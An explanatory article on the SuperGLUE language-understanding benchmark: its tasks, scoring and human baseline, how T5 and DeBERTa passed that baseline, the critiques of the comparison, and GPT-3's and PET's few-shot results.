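# SuperGLUE: the 2019 language understanding benchmark and how models passed its human baseline

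## Why GLUE was replaced, and how SuperGLUE is built and scored

SuperGLUE is a benchmark for understanding written English. Researchers use its fixed set of eight tasks and its scoring rule to compare computer systems with one another and with people. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) presented it in *SuperGLUE* as the successor to GLUE, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, which six of the paper's eight authors had released the year before. The eight worked at New York University, Facebook AI Research, the University of Washington and DeepMind. Each system receives a single SuperGLUE score from 0 to 100. The human baseline, an estimate of what people score on the same tasks, is 89.8.

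Both benchmarks date from a period when the usual way of building language systems was changing. Until about 2018, most developers designed a separate model for each task. The newer method has two stages. In pretraining, developers train a neural network on large amounts of unlabelled text, for example by making it predict the next word or a word they have masked. In fine-tuning, they train the same network further on labelled examples of one task, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. If pretraining teaches a network something general about language, the network should do better on many different tasks. Testing this requires many tasks, one way of scoring them, and a public ranking of the results, called a leaderboard.

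### How models outran GLUE

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, provided all of this by combining nine existing English datasets. In some tasks a system had to judge a single sentence, for instance whether it was grammatical. In others it had to decide whether two sentences meant the same thing, or whether the first entailed the second. Entrants ran their systems on the test sentences and uploaded the predictions to a website, which returned a score for each task and an average. The best baseline the team trained scored 70.0, and they concluded that existing methods could not solve GLUE.

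That held for a few months. In June 2018 OpenAI's GPT, a network pretrained on the text of some 11,000 books, scored 72.8. Google's BERT followed in October with 80.2 according to the SuperGLUE team, or 80.5 according to its developers in *BERT* (2018). BERT was pretrained to fill in masked words using the text on both sides, and Google released the code, so other groups could build on it. Quanta Magazine's *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (2019) recounts that GLUE had no human baseline until February 2019, when Samuel Bowman, one of its creators, and a doctoral student added one. The baseline was 87.1. When the team circulated a first draft of the SuperGLUE paper that spring, the best system was still 3.3 points below the human baseline. By early July XLNet, another pretrained model, had reached 88.4.

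In *Human vs. Muppet*, Nangia and Bowman (2019) explain how they measured the human score of 87.1. They gave paid online crowdworkers short instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Five workers then labelled each of up to 500 test items per task, and the majority answer counted. Nangia and Bowman rightly call the result conservative, since the workers had far less practice than any system that passed it. On one task, deciding whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, BERT scored more than 12 points above the workers on F1, a metric that combines precision and recall. BERT had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and Nangia and Bowman themselves struggled to write instructions that matched the labels. When they fine-tuned BERT on no more than 500 examples per task, its GLUE score dropped from 80.5 to 68.5. On the items where all five workers agreed, people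 scored 93.7 and the fully trained BERT scored 83.5.

WNLI, one of GLUE's nine tasks, also had a large effect on when models passed the human estimate. It is a set of pronoun puzzles with only 634 training examples, and as late as May 2019 no system had beaten the 65.1 accuracy of always giving the more common answer. People scored 95.9. The BERT paper called the set "problematic" and left it out of its average. Within a few months, several groups found a way to generate extra training data for it, which raised the best accuracy to 90.4, and *XLNet* (2019) reports a special training loss for the task. The rise from 65.1 to 90.4 adds 2.8 points to the GLUE score, about twice the margin by which XLNet passed the human estimate.

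GLUE also came with a diagnostic set of about 1,100 hand-built entailment examples, each tagged with the linguistic phenomenon it involves. Results on this set are reported separately and do not count towards the main score. The best models had reached only 0.42 on a correlation measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, against 0.80 for people. The human score comes from six language-processing researchers who labelled 50 sentence pairs, so the comparison is with experts. In some categories, models did worse than chance. One such category covers sentences in which negation reverses the usual direction of inference. For example, "nobody bought fruit" entails "nobody bought apples", although "somebody bought fruit" does not entail "somebody bought apples". Wang and colleagues had found in 2018 that their baseline models applied the usual direction to such sentences and so got them backwards.

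By the summer of 2019, models no longer scored below people on GLUE overall, but the diagnostic set still exposed large failures. The team judged that GLUE was no longer a suitable measure of progress and built a harder benchmark.

### Choosing the tasks

They set six conditions for a task:

- It had to test the ability to understand and reason about English text.
- It had to be beyond current systems but solvable by most college-educated English speakers, which excluded medical notes and scientific papers.
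- It needed an automatic metric that agrees well with human judgement. Many text-generation tasks fail on this point.
- Public training data had to exist already, preferably together with test labels that could stay private.
- Inputs and outputs had to be simple, so that entrants would not spend their effort on machinery for a single task.
- The licence had to permit research use and redistribution.

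The SuperGLUE team made an open call for tasks and received about 30 proposals. It rejected many because of their licensing or format, or because they were too easy. The team then tested a BERT-based system and a group of crowdworkers on each remaining task, and kept the task only if people could do it without long training and clearly outscored BERT.

In PAWS-Wiki, the task is to judge whether two Wikipedia sentences that share nearly all their words are paraphrases. For example, "She flew from Oslo to Rome" and "she flew from Rome to Oslo" would not be paraphrases. PAWS-Wiki failed the filter because BERT reached 91.9% accuracy and the crowdworkers 84%. A task on whether search queries are well-formed questions also failed. People beat BERT there by 88.4 to 82.3, but the team considered a six-point lead too small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such human scores depend on how clear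 the instructions were and how hard the workers tried. An attentive reader could probably score above 84% on PAWS-Wiki.

Difficulty in this sense depends on the particular model, instructions and pool of workers used to measure it. The gap at launch was averaged only over tasks on which BERT was weak in early 2019, because those on which it had matched crowdworkers had already been removed. The gap is therefore a poor guide to how far machines trailed people on language tasks in general. There was also little reason to expect it to last, since a model with a different pretraining recipe might not share BERT's weaknesses. In *Evaluating Recent Progress Toward General-Purpose Language Understanding Models*, Bowman (2020) raised a related worry that benchmarks risk encouraging models that are "different but not better" when their makers filter the examples to be hard for current models. SuperGLUE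 used a milder form of this selection, since it removed whole tasks rather than single examples.

### The eight tasks

Of the eight tasks, RTE and the pronoun puzzles come from GLUE, though the puzzles appear in a new format as WSC. The other six are new. The counts below come from the files distributed by TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library.

| Task | What goes in | What comes out | Metric | Training / test examples |
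|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | A Wikipedia passage and a question that a Google user typed | Yes or no | Accuracy | 9,427 / 3,245 |
| CB | A short text containing an embedded clause, and that clause as a separate statement | Entailed, contradicted or neither | Accuracy and F1 | 250 / 250 |
| COPA | A sentence and two possible causes or effects | The more plausible one | Accuracy | 400 / 500 |
| MultiRC | A paragraph, a question and a list of candidate answers | True or false for each answer | F1 and exact match | 27,243 / 9,693 answers |
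| ReCoRD | A news article and a sentence with one name blanked out | The missing name | F1 and exact match | 100,730 / 10,000 |
| RTE | Two pieces of text | Whether the first entails the second | Accuracy | 2,490 / 3,000 |
| WiC | Two snippets that share a word | Whether the word has the same sense in both | Accuracy | 5,428 / 1,400 |
| WSC | A sentence with one pronoun and one noun marked | Whether the pronoun refers to the noun | Accuracy | 554 / 146 |

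The published paper lists only 300 test examples for RTE. This looks like a misprint, since Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets and models, also counts 3,000.

COPA tests causal reasoning. For example, a system might read "The kitchen floor was wet" and have to choose between two possible causes: the dishwasher had leaked, or the dishwasher was new. Both options mention the dishwasher, so matching words does not help. The system has to rely on the fact that leaks leave water behind.

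WSC requires knowledge of who would do what. In "Nora lent Ines her bicycle because she had missed the bus", the correct output is true when "she" and "Ines" are marked, because the person who missed the bus needs a bicycle. It is false when "she" and "Nora" are marked. Grammar allows either reading, and changing the ending to "because she was not using it" would make Nora the likelier referent. The test items in SuperGLUE are mostly easier than this. They come from works of fiction and, according to the dataset's description, are more straightforward, with many nouns to choose from and little or no real ambiguity.

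CB tests whether a system can tell if a speaker is committed to the truth of something they mention. Someone who says "I doubt that the shop is open" is not claiming that the shop is open, so a system that only spots the words "the shop is open" will get it wrong. People rated how committed each speaker seemed, and SuperGLUE uses only the texts on which the raters largely agreed.

SuperGLUE scores MultiRC and ReCoRD with two metrics each because an answer can be partly right. A MultiRC question has about five candidate answers, and any number of them may be true. F1 gives credit for each candidate correctly labelled as true, while exact match gives credit only if every candidate is labelled correctly. ReCoRD gives partial credit for matching words. A system that returns "Rossello" where the article has "Ricardo Rossello" gets some credit under F1 but none under exact match, unless the article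 also uses the short form for the same man.

SuperGLUE's training sets are small, apart from ReCoRD's. Half of its tasks have fewer than 3,000 training examples, while GLUE's two largest had more than 360,000 each. A system therefore has to learn most of its English from other data, and the team expected progress to require better ways of learning from few examples and transferring knowledge between tasks.

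### The score

The SuperGLUE score is an average of averages. For a task with two metrics, the mean of the two is the task score. The mean of the eight task scores is the SuperGLUE score:

$$\text{SuperGLUE score} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{t=1}^{8}\left(\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t} s_{t,j}\right)$$

Here $m_t$ is the number of metrics for task $t$, either one or two, and $s_{t,j}$ is the system's result on metric $j$ of that task, from 0 to 100. For example, people score 81.8 on F1 and 51.9 on exact match in MultiRC. The average, 66.85, is their task score, which contributes 66.85 / 8, or about 8.4 points, to the human baseline.

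Wang and colleagues weighted the tasks equally because they had no fair criterion for doing otherwise. WSC has 146 test items and ReCoRD has 10,000, yet each supplies an eighth of the score, so a single WSC answer moves the total by almost 0.09 points, nearly seventy times as much as a ReCoRD answer. The usable part of the scale is also shorter than 0 to 100. A program that always gives the most frequent answer scored 47.7 on the development data, the labelled examples entrants use to check their work. People score 89.8, and about two thirds of the 10.2 points they lose come from MultiRC and from WiC, where they score 80.

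### Private labels and diagnostic sets

Entrants can download the test inputs but not the answers. They submit a file of predictions, an automatic grader scores it, and they decide whether to publish the result. The rules allow two submissions a day and six a month. Without a limit, a team could fit a system to the hidden labels by submitting many variants and keeping the one that scored best. The rules also forbid using the test inputs in development and sharing information between test items. Otherwise, entrants may use any method and nearly any data, public or private.

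SuperGLUE keeps GLUE's diagnostic set and adds a second. The first has 1,104 sentence pairs and covers a broad range of linguistic phenomena and world knowledge. SuperGLUE merges its "contradiction" and "neutral" labels into one, so that entrants can use the model they fine-tuned for RTE. Crowdworkers also labelled a sample of these pairs, reaching 88% accuracy and a correlation of 0.77, close to the 0.80 that six researchers reached on the three-label version.

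SuperGLUE adds Winogender, a test for gender bias in how systems resolve pronouns. Its 356 items come in pairs that are identical except for the gender of one pronoun. A pair might concern a surgeon and a patient, with "he" in one version and "she" in the other, and the question in both is whether the pronoun refers to the surgeon. The gender parity score is the percentage of pairs for which the system gives the same answer to both versions. A system that answers "yes" to every item scores 100, so the parity score is meaningful only alongside high accuracy. Wang and colleagues add that a good result does not show that a system is free of bias, although a poor one can reveal it.

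### The human baseline and the starting gap

The human scores for WiC, MultiRC and ReCoRD came from the papers that introduced those datasets, and the RTE score of 93.6 came from earlier work by Nangia and Bowman. The team hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, at an average of $23.75 an hour, to measure human performance on BoolQ, CB, COPA, WSC and the diagnostics.

Each worker first practised on up to 30 development examples and could check every answer against the correct one. Those who completed at least five and scored at or above the median went on to the test items. The team drew 100 at random from each test set, except for WSC, where workers labelled all 146. Five people answered each item, and the majority decided. On COPA and WSC, the majority answers were all correct. The baseline reflects the combined answers of a small panel of selected and briefly trained non-experts,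 whose individual mistakes tend to be outvoted. Later critics have questioned what a comparison with it proves.

The machine baselines were versions of BERT, with a separate copy fine-tuned for each task. In the stronger version, four of the copies were also trained on a larger, related dataset before fine-tuning. This was an entailment dataset for BoolQ, CB and RTE, and a set of sentence-continuation questions for COPA. The stronger version scored 71.5, 18.3 points below the human baseline. The gap was widest on WSC, at more than 30 points, and only about ten points on CB and WiC.

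Wang and colleagues conceded that this gap was not massive, even though they had kept only the hardest of the tasks submitted to them. They took this as a sign that models like BERT were already fairly good at understanding sentences that weren't written to trick them. They still expected the remaining gap to be hard to close, and cited the perfect human scores on WSC and COPA as evidence of how much room for improvement remained.

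## How models passed the human baseline, and what the comparison shows

Within months, models closed most of the 18-point gap between BERT and the human baseline of 89.8. By October 2019, RoBERTa had reached 84.6. Facebook built it by retraining BERT with an improved recipe that included more pretraining. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa processed about 2.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), some sixteen times as many as BERT. RoBERTa scored 13 points higher than BERT without a new type of network, which suggests that many of BERT's errors came from too little training.

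Raffel's team at Google then raised the top score to 88.9 with a model called T5. That was 0.9 points below the human baseline, and no model passed the baseline until the last days of 2020.

### T5 and the effect of size

T5, short for Text-to-Text Transfer Transformer, is a Transformer, the same type of neural network that BERT uses. A BERT-style system ends in a component that picks one of the labels a task allows, whereas T5 produces its answer as text, so one network and one training method can serve every task.

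The team collected about 750 gigabytes of cleaned web text, removed 15% of the tokens, in short runs, and trained the network to fill them in. They also mixed labelled examples from many tasks into this training. For SuperGLUE, they turned each example into a single string that begins with the task's name. An RTE string contains both texts, and the network learns to output the word for the correct label. An output that matched no label would have counted as wrong, but the network never produced one.

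The format changed WSC more than the other tasks. Raffel and colleagues marked only the pronoun, rather than both a pronoun and a noun, and trained T5 to name the noun it refers to. For "Nora lent Ines her bicycle because she had missed the bus", the target is "Ines". They compared T5's output with the noun in the original question to get a true or false answer. A training example labelled "false" does not identify the right noun, so they dropped about half of the WSC training set and added about 1,000 examples from another pronoun dataset. T5 scored 93.8 on WSC, up from RoBERTa's 89.0, but a better pretrained network may account for only part of that rise.

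The clearest evidence about what drove the overall gains comes from the five sizes of T5 that the team trained, measured by number of parameters, or weights.

| Parameters | SuperGLUE score | COPA |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 63.3 | 46.0 |
| 220 million | 76.2 | 71.2 |
| 770 million | 82.3 | 83.4 |
| 3 billion | 86.4 | 92.0 |
| 11 billion | 88.9 | 94.8 |

The smallest model did worse on COPA than guessing, which would score 50. Raffel and colleagues call the increase to 11 billion parameters the most important factor in their best results. Pretraining mattered at least as much. In a separate experiment on development data, a 220-million-parameter model averaged 71.4 with pretraining and 53.0 without it. Always giving the most frequent answer scores 47.7, so the network learned very little from the labelled examples alone.

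T5's score differs between publications. The figure of 88.9 is the mean of the task results in the team's original table. By January 2021 the leaderboard listed the 11-billion-parameter model at 89.3, with higher results on five tasks and the same results on COPA, RTE and WSC. Some papers from 2020 give 89.0. All three figures for plain T5 are just below the human baseline.

### DeBERTa and the crossing

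The model that did pass it was Microsoft's DeBERTa, which has 1.5 billion parameters, about a seventh of T5's. He, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *DeBERTa*, changed how a Transformer handles word order. A Transformer repeatedly updates its representation of each word by mixing in information from the other words. Attention weights set how much each of the others contributes. In BERT, a single vector (a list of numbers) stands for both a word's content and its position in the text. DeBERTa keeps two vectors, and it builds the attention between words $i$ and $j$ from three products, shown here in simplified form:

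$$A_{i,j} = H_i H_j^\top + H_i P_{j|i}^\top + P_{i|j} H_j^\top$$

$H_i$ is the content vector of word $i$, and $P_{i|j}$ encodes its position relative to word $j$. The first product compares the two words' content. The other two combine one word's content with the other's relative position, so the network can learn, for example, that "deep" matters more to "learning" when the words are adjacent than when they are in different sentences.

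Relative positions are sometimes not enough to predict a hidden word. If "store" and "mall" are both hidden in "a new store opened beside the new mall", each gap follows the word "new", and only their places in the sentence distinguish the subject from the other noun. DeBERTa therefore adds absolute positions just before it predicts the hidden words. For SuperGLUE, the team also fine-tuned the model on slightly distorted word vectors, so that small changes in the input would not change its answers.

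Removing any of the position-related parts from a smaller DeBERTa lowered its results on other benchmarks. On RACE, a set of reading questions from school exams, the score fell from 71.7 to between 69.3 and 70.3. The effect of these parts on the SuperGLUE score is harder to isolate, because the large version also had more pretraining text, a bigger vocabulary and an extra layer. Pengcheng He and colleagues credit the increase in size for the model passing the human baseline, but size cannot be the whole explanation, because T5 was seven times as large and scored lower.

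A single DeBERTa model had scored 89.9 by 29 December 2020. By 6 January 2021, a DeBERTa ensemble, which combines the predictions of several trained models, led the leaderboard with 90.3, followed by a Google entry called T5 + Meena at 90.2. Synced's *Microsoft DeBERTa Tops Human Performance on SuperGLUE NLU Benchmark* (2021) names plain T5 as the previous leader, so T5 + Meena probably arrived after the single DeBERTa model, in the week before 6 January. VentureBeat reported in January 2021 that Google had not yet explained what it had changed.

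### Where the points came from

The table compares the human baseline with T5 and the single DeBERTa model, using the leaderboard results of 6 January 2021. For tasks with two metrics, it shows their mean.

| Task | People | T5 | DeBERTa | DeBERTa minus people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 89.0 | 91.2 | 90.4 | +1.4 |
| CB | 97.35 | 95.35 | 96.05 | −1.3 |
| COPA | 100.0 | 94.8 | 96.8 | −3.2 |
| MultiRC | 66.85 | 75.7 | 75.95 | +9.1 |
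| ReCoRD | 91.5 | 93.75 | 94.3 | +2.8 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 92.5 | 93.2 | −0.4 |
| WiC | 80.0 | 76.9 | 76.4 | −3.6 |
| WSC | 100.0 | 93.8 | 95.9 | −4.1 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **89.8** | **89.3** | **89.9** | **+0.1** |
| Mean without MultiRC | 93.1 | 91.2 | 91.9 | −1.2 |

People still did better on five of the eight tasks. DeBERTa led by a total of 13.3 points on the other three and trailed by a total of 12.6 on those five. Averaged over eight tasks, the 0.7-point difference is a lead of just under 0.09, which rounds to 0.1. DeBERTa got six of the 146 WSC items wrong, and a seventh mistake would have erased almost all of that lead.

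MultiRC had the largest effect. The human score on this task is low mainly because of exact match, on which people scored 51.9 and DeBERTa 63.7. If SuperGLUE had scored MultiRC on F1 alone, people would have stayed ahead by about 0.25 points. Without MultiRC, the DeBERTa ensemble and T5 + Meena would both have averaged about 92.3, below the human average of 93.1. RoBERTa had already beaten people on MultiRC in 2019, by 68.45 to 66.85.

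This alone does not show that people were ahead, because removing a task after seeing the results can favour either side. Without WSC, for example, DeBERTa's lead would grow to 0.7. DeBERTa also stays ahead under the geometric mean, which penalises a single very low score more heavily, with 89.5 against 89.1 for people.

A lead of 0.1 points is also small compared with chance variation. When Raffel and colleagues trained their 220-million-parameter model ten times from scratch, its average SuperGLUE score on development data had a standard deviation of 0.4. Larger models may vary less, but the team warns that unstable results on small tasks such as CB and COPA make the overall score a poor basis for close comparisons. The human score is also uncertain, partly because people answered only 100 BoolQ questions. A score of 89% on a random sample of that size has a standard error of about three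 points, which amounts to 0.4 points on the SuperGLUE score, more than four times DeBERTa's lead. The results at the turn of 2021 are best read as a tie on the average, with large differences between tasks.

### Objections to the human baseline

Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, argue that the comparison was unfair to people. They first point out that on most tasks models answered the full test set, while people answered only part of it: 3% for BoolQ, 17% for RTE, 20% for COPA, 21% for WiC and 40% for CB. Both answered every item only on MultiRC, ReCoRD and WSC. Sampling makes the human scores less precise, but a random sample does not in itself favour the models.

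The way researchers paid people and combined their answers could have lowered the human baseline. Workers on ReCoRD earned about $3.60 an hour, while the SuperGLUE team paid $23.75 an hour for the tasks it measured itself. MultiRC's creators did not report what they paid. The WiC score is an average over individual annotators, who scored between 79 and 82. A majority vote, which most of the other tasks used, would probably have raised that score, and people already led models on WiC.

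Errors in the answer key are a more serious problem. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet according to the key, it is bad to wash your hair with it. In a MultiRC question about what changes an object's motion, the key marks "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful reader will treat the two answers alike and lose the exact-match credit for the whole question. Declerck and colleagues consider a related fault very frequent in MultiRC, where the key is right only if readers combine separate candidate answers, although the instructions are to judge each one independently. But they do not count the errors, and since SuperGLUE's test labels are private, their examples probably come mostly from the public training and development data.

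Wrong labels lower both human and model scores, but a model can learn the labeling patterns behind them when it is fine-tuned on the training set. In CB, for instance, the label is usually "entailed" when the statement appears word for word in the text, and "contradicted" when a phrase such as "I don't think" comes before it. The critics believe that such cases should often be labeled neutral, because not thinking something is true does not make it false. This objection is weak for CB, which concerns what the speaker seems to believe, because in ordinary English "I don't think they should abolish it" expresses the view that they shouldn't.

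Declerck and colleagues cite earlier work on entailment as evidence that models exploit such shortcuts. In several datasets, systems that saw only the second of two sentences were still more accurate than always giving the most common answer. BERT's accuracy fell to chance or below on test sets designed to make the usual cues misleading. These experiments used other datasets and older models, so they do not measure how much T5 or DeBERTa gained from shortcuts on SuperGLUE.

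Raffel and colleagues had raised a different suspicion in 2019, after T5 beat people by a wide margin on MultiRC and ReCoRD. They suggested that the metrics for these reading tasks might favour machine-made answers, but did not test the idea. Inconsistent labels could produce the same pattern on MultiRC, where exact match gives no credit unless a response fully agrees with the answer key.

People can disagree widely about the right answers in WiC. At a conference in Copenhagen in 2022, the critics asked 25 participants to judge six WiC items, and the majority agreed with the key on only three. By 17 votes to 7, they decided that "fall" has different senses in "fall asleep" and "she fell to pieces", although the key lists them as the same. By 18 to 7, they decided that "picture" has the same sense in "a depressing picture of life in Poland" and "no clear picture of himself", although the key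 lists them as different. At least three of the six items also appear in the critics' list of problematic cases, so the exercise does not show how common such disputes are. Still, disagreements with the key probably account for some of the 20 points missing from the human score of 80.

Declerck and colleagues conclude that there is no real evidence of superhuman language ability in these models. They add that their criticism does not prove that people were still better. Showing that would require a new comparison under fair conditions, which they did not carry out.

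Microsoft called passing the human baseline an important milestone towards general AI, but wrote that DeBERTa was "by no means" at the human level of language understanding, because people can take on a new task with little or no demonstration. The SuperGLUE team's crowdworkers had indeed practised on far fewer examples than DeBERTa was trained on.

### The plateau

Samuel Bowman told VentureBeat in January 2021 that there was no reason to expect the benchmark to detect further progress "beyond a small remaining margin". Later results confirmed this. Vega v2, a model with 6 billion parameters, took first place on 8 October 2022 with a score of 91.3, one point above the DeBERTa ensemble's score 21 months earlier. The human baseline had dropped to eighth place by the time Declerck and colleagues recorded the leaderboard. The table gives their figures for the top five systems on the tasks scored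 only by accuracy and on the entailment diagnostic.

| System | BoolQ | COPA | RTE | WiC | WSC | Entailment diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vega v2 | 90.5 | 99.4 | 96.0 | 77.4 | 98.6 | −0.4 |
| ST-MoE-32B | 92.4 | 99.2 | 93.5 | 77.7 | 96.6 | 72.3 |
| Turing NLR v5 | 92.0 | 98.2 | 94.1 | 77.1 | 97.3 | 67.8 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | 91.0 | 97.4 | 92.6 | 77.4 | 97.3 | 68.6 |
| PaLM 540B | 91.9 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 77.4 | 95.9 | 72.9 |
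| People | 89.0 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 76.6 |

All five systems scored roughly 90 to 91 overall. The benchmark is saturated, meaning that the top scores are too close together to separate the systems. Google's PaLM has 540 billion parameters, ninety times as many as Vega v2, but ranked below it. The largest version of Turing NLR v5, which also ranked above PaLM, has 5.4 billion parameters, according to Microsoft's *Efficiently and effectively scaling up language model pretraining*.

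Little of the remaining room for improvement was useful for measuring progress. Vega v2 got only three of COPA's 500 test items wrong and two of WSC's 146. On WiC, none of the five matched the 77.9 that T5 + Meena had scored in January 2021. The DeBERTa ensemble lost about 60% of its missing points on MultiRC and WiC, whose answer keys the critics dispute. Further gains on those tasks might partly reflect a better fit to the annotators' habits.

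Vega v2's score of −0.4 on the entailment diagnostic almost certainly does not reflect its ability. The score is a correlation multiplied by 100, so −0.4 is chance level. Wang and colleagues ask entrants to produce these predictions with the model they fine-tuned for RTE, and Vega v2 had the best RTE score of the five. Real predictions from that model should have scored around 70, close to the others. Its developers may have uploaded placeholder answers or a file in the wrong order, neither of which would have lowered their overall score. They cannot have submitted the same label for every item, because that would score exactly 0, as an example from Hugging Face shows.

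The same doubt applies to Vega v2's perfect 100 for gender parity on Winogender, because a model that gave the same answer every time would also score 100. Declerck and colleagues count that result among the six tasks out of ten on which machines beat people. Of the eight tasks that make up the SuperGLUE score, machines are ahead on five, according to their figures.

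## GPT-3 and SuperGLUE as a test of learning from a few examples

BERT, T5 and DeBERTa all learned SuperGLUE's tasks by fine-tuning on its training sets. OpenAI tested GPT-3 on the benchmark without changing the model's weights. GPT-3 is a Transformer with 175 billion parameters that predicts each token from the text before it. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) gave it a prompt containing 32 labelled examples of a task and the item to be solved, a method they call few-shot learning. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 on the test sets. BERT-Large, fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, had scored 69.0, and T5, the best fine-tuned model at the time, had scored 89.0.

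The team avoided fine-tuning because thousands of labelled examples are hard to collect for every new task, people can learn a task without that many, and fine-tuned models can pick up shortcuts that inflate their scores. A few-shot SuperGLUE score therefore measures how well one general model picks up a task from its prompt, rather than how well developers can train a model for that task, as fine-tuned scores do.

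For tasks with fixed options, the team compared the probabilities GPT-3 assigned to each option as the next piece of text. GPT-3 retained no information between test items. The team drew the 32 examples at random from the training set, with a new draw for every test item except on WSC and MultiRC.

The gap between GPT-3's 32 examples and BERT's 125,000 is smaller on most tasks, because ReCoRD alone supplies about four fifths of BERT's examples and several tasks have only a few hundred. GPT-3 also used about 590 times as much computation in pretraining as BERT-Large. The score of 69.0 is from the weaker BERT baseline, and the stronger one was only 0.3 points behind GPT-3.

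### Two profiles behind similar averages

The table breaks down GPT-3's lead over BERT-Large, using the mean of the two metrics where a task has two.

| Task | BERT-Large, fine-tuned | GPT-3, 32 examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 70.6 | 92.0 | +21.4 |
| ReCoRD | 71.65 | 90.65 | +19.0 |
| WSC | 64.6 | 80.1 | +15.5 |
| MultiRC | 47.05 | 52.95 | +5.9 |
| BoolQ | 77.4 | 76.4 | −1.0 |
| RTE | 71.7 | 69.0 | −2.7 |
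| CB | 79.65 | 63.8 | −15.9 |
| WiC | 69.6 | 49.4 | −20.2 |
| **SuperGLUE score** | **69.0** | **71.8** | **+2.8** |

GPT-3 and BERT-Large have similar averages but are good at different things. Apart from MultiRC, BERT-Large's task scores all lie between 64 and 80, while GPT-3's range from 49 to 92. GPT-3 came within three points of T5 on COPA but did no better than random guessing on WiC.

The form of the tasks explains this pattern better than the amount of labelled data does. GPT-3 had one of its largest leads over BERT on ReCoRD, where BERT had the most labelled examples, and one of its largest deficits on CB, where BERT had the fewest. In COPA and ReCoRD, the model picks the option that makes the most plausible text, which is close to what GPT-3 did in pretraining. In WiC, CB and RTE, it has to compare two pieces of text. Brown and colleagues tried several phrasings for WiC, and none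 worked well. They suspected that reading from left to right was part of the problem, because GPT-3 processes the first snippet before it has seen the second, whereas BERT processes both together.

The gain on WSC may owe something to format, since GPT-3, like T5, had to name the noun instead of judging a marked one.

### Model size and number of examples

Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3 to see how few-shot learning changes with size. These are the averages on SuperGLUE's development data:

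| Parameters | One example | 32 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 54.4 | 50.1 |
| 350 million | 55.1 | 56.2 |
| 760 million | 56.7 | 56.8 |
| 1.3 billion | 57.8 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 61.2 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 59.7 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 64.3 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 68.9 | 73.2 |

With 32 examples, the average score rose by 23 points as model size increased 1,400-fold. The extra examples also helped larger models more. The smallest model scored lower with 32 examples than with one, while the largest scored 4.3 points higher. Brown and colleagues concluded that larger models are better at learning from their prompts.

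The average score fell slightly between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, mainly because of RTE and CB. Their development sets have only 277 and 56 items, so the dip may well be noise. The same two tasks accounted for about half of the gain between 13 and 175 billion parameters. On RTE, only the largest model was convincingly better than guessing. The average rose fairly smoothly overall, but individual tasks varied. Some improved steadily, others improved mainly at the larger sizes, and WiC stayed between 49 and 56 at every size.

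The paper also states that GPT-3 needs fewer than eight examples per task to beat fine-tuned BERT-Large. The evidence is a graph that compares GPT-3's scores on the development sets with BERT's score on the test sets, which the caption describes as "not directly comparable". With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 1.4 points lower on the test sets than on the development sets.

The claim is still plausible. According to the caption, going from one example to eight improved GPT-3 by roughly the 2.5-point difference between the two BERT baselines. That puts GPT-3 at about 71.4 with eight examples. Subtracting 1.4 leaves 70.0, one point above BERT-Large. This is an estimate, because the team submitted only the 32-example version to the test server.

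### Overlap with GPT-3's training text

GPT-3 learned from a large part of the public web, which might have contained SuperGLUE items. Its developers tried to remove overlapping text before training, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. Instead, they flagged every item that shared a run of words, usually 13, with the training text and scored GPT-3 again on the rest.

| Task | Items flagged | Score on all items | Score on unflagged items |
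|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD | 61% | 89.5 | 88.2 |
| BoolQ | 60% | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| MultiRC | 59% | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| WSC | 40% | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| WiC | 8% | 51.4 | 51.3 |
| RTE | 8% | 71.5 | 71.5 |
| CB | 7% | 80.4 | 78.8 |
| COPA | 3% | 93.0 | 92.8 |

These are development scores on one metric per task. An item can be flagged even if the training text doesn't give away its answer. For three other reading datasets, the team found the passages in the training text but not the questions and answers, and the same may be true of BoolQ and MultiRC. The team also found 132 puzzles from the original Winograd set, which is closely related to WSC, but in a different format from the one they used for testing.

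The unflagged items might be easier, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Even so, overlap probably doesn't explain GPT-3's lead over BERT-Large. On COPA, the team flagged only three of the 100 items. On ReCoRD, the score dropped by 1.3 points, while GPT-3's lead was 19 points.

### A small model with 32 labelled examples

In *It's Not Just Size That Matters*, Schick and Schütze (2020) matched GPT-3's result with ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT with 223 million parameters. GPT-3's result had seemed to suggest that learning from so few examples required an enormous model. Schick and Schütze's method, pattern-exploiting training (PET), scored 74.0 on the test sets, and an iterative version, iPET, scored 75.4.

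PET turns each task into filling a blank, which is what ALBERT did in pretraining. For BoolQ, one pattern gives the passage and the question, followed by "Answer:" and a blank. The word "yes" stands for one label and "no" for the other. If $s(y \mid x)$ is the model's raw score for the word that stands for label $y$ when the input is $x$, the probability of that label is

$$q(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{s(y \mid x)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s(y' \mid x)}}$$

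where the sum runs over all the labels the task allows. Schick and Schütze wrote several patterns for most tasks and fine-tuned three copies of ALBERT on the 32 examples for each pattern. The copies then jointly labelled up to 20,000 unlabelled examples per task, and a final classifier learned from those labels. In iPET, the copies go through several rounds of training, in which they learn from examples that other copies have labelled with high confidence. Schick and Schütze released their 32-example training sets and the unlabelled data as FewGLUE.

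Using blanks raised PET's average score on the CB, RTE and MultiRC development data to 66.6, compared with 43.0 for ordinary fine-tuning on the same 32 examples.
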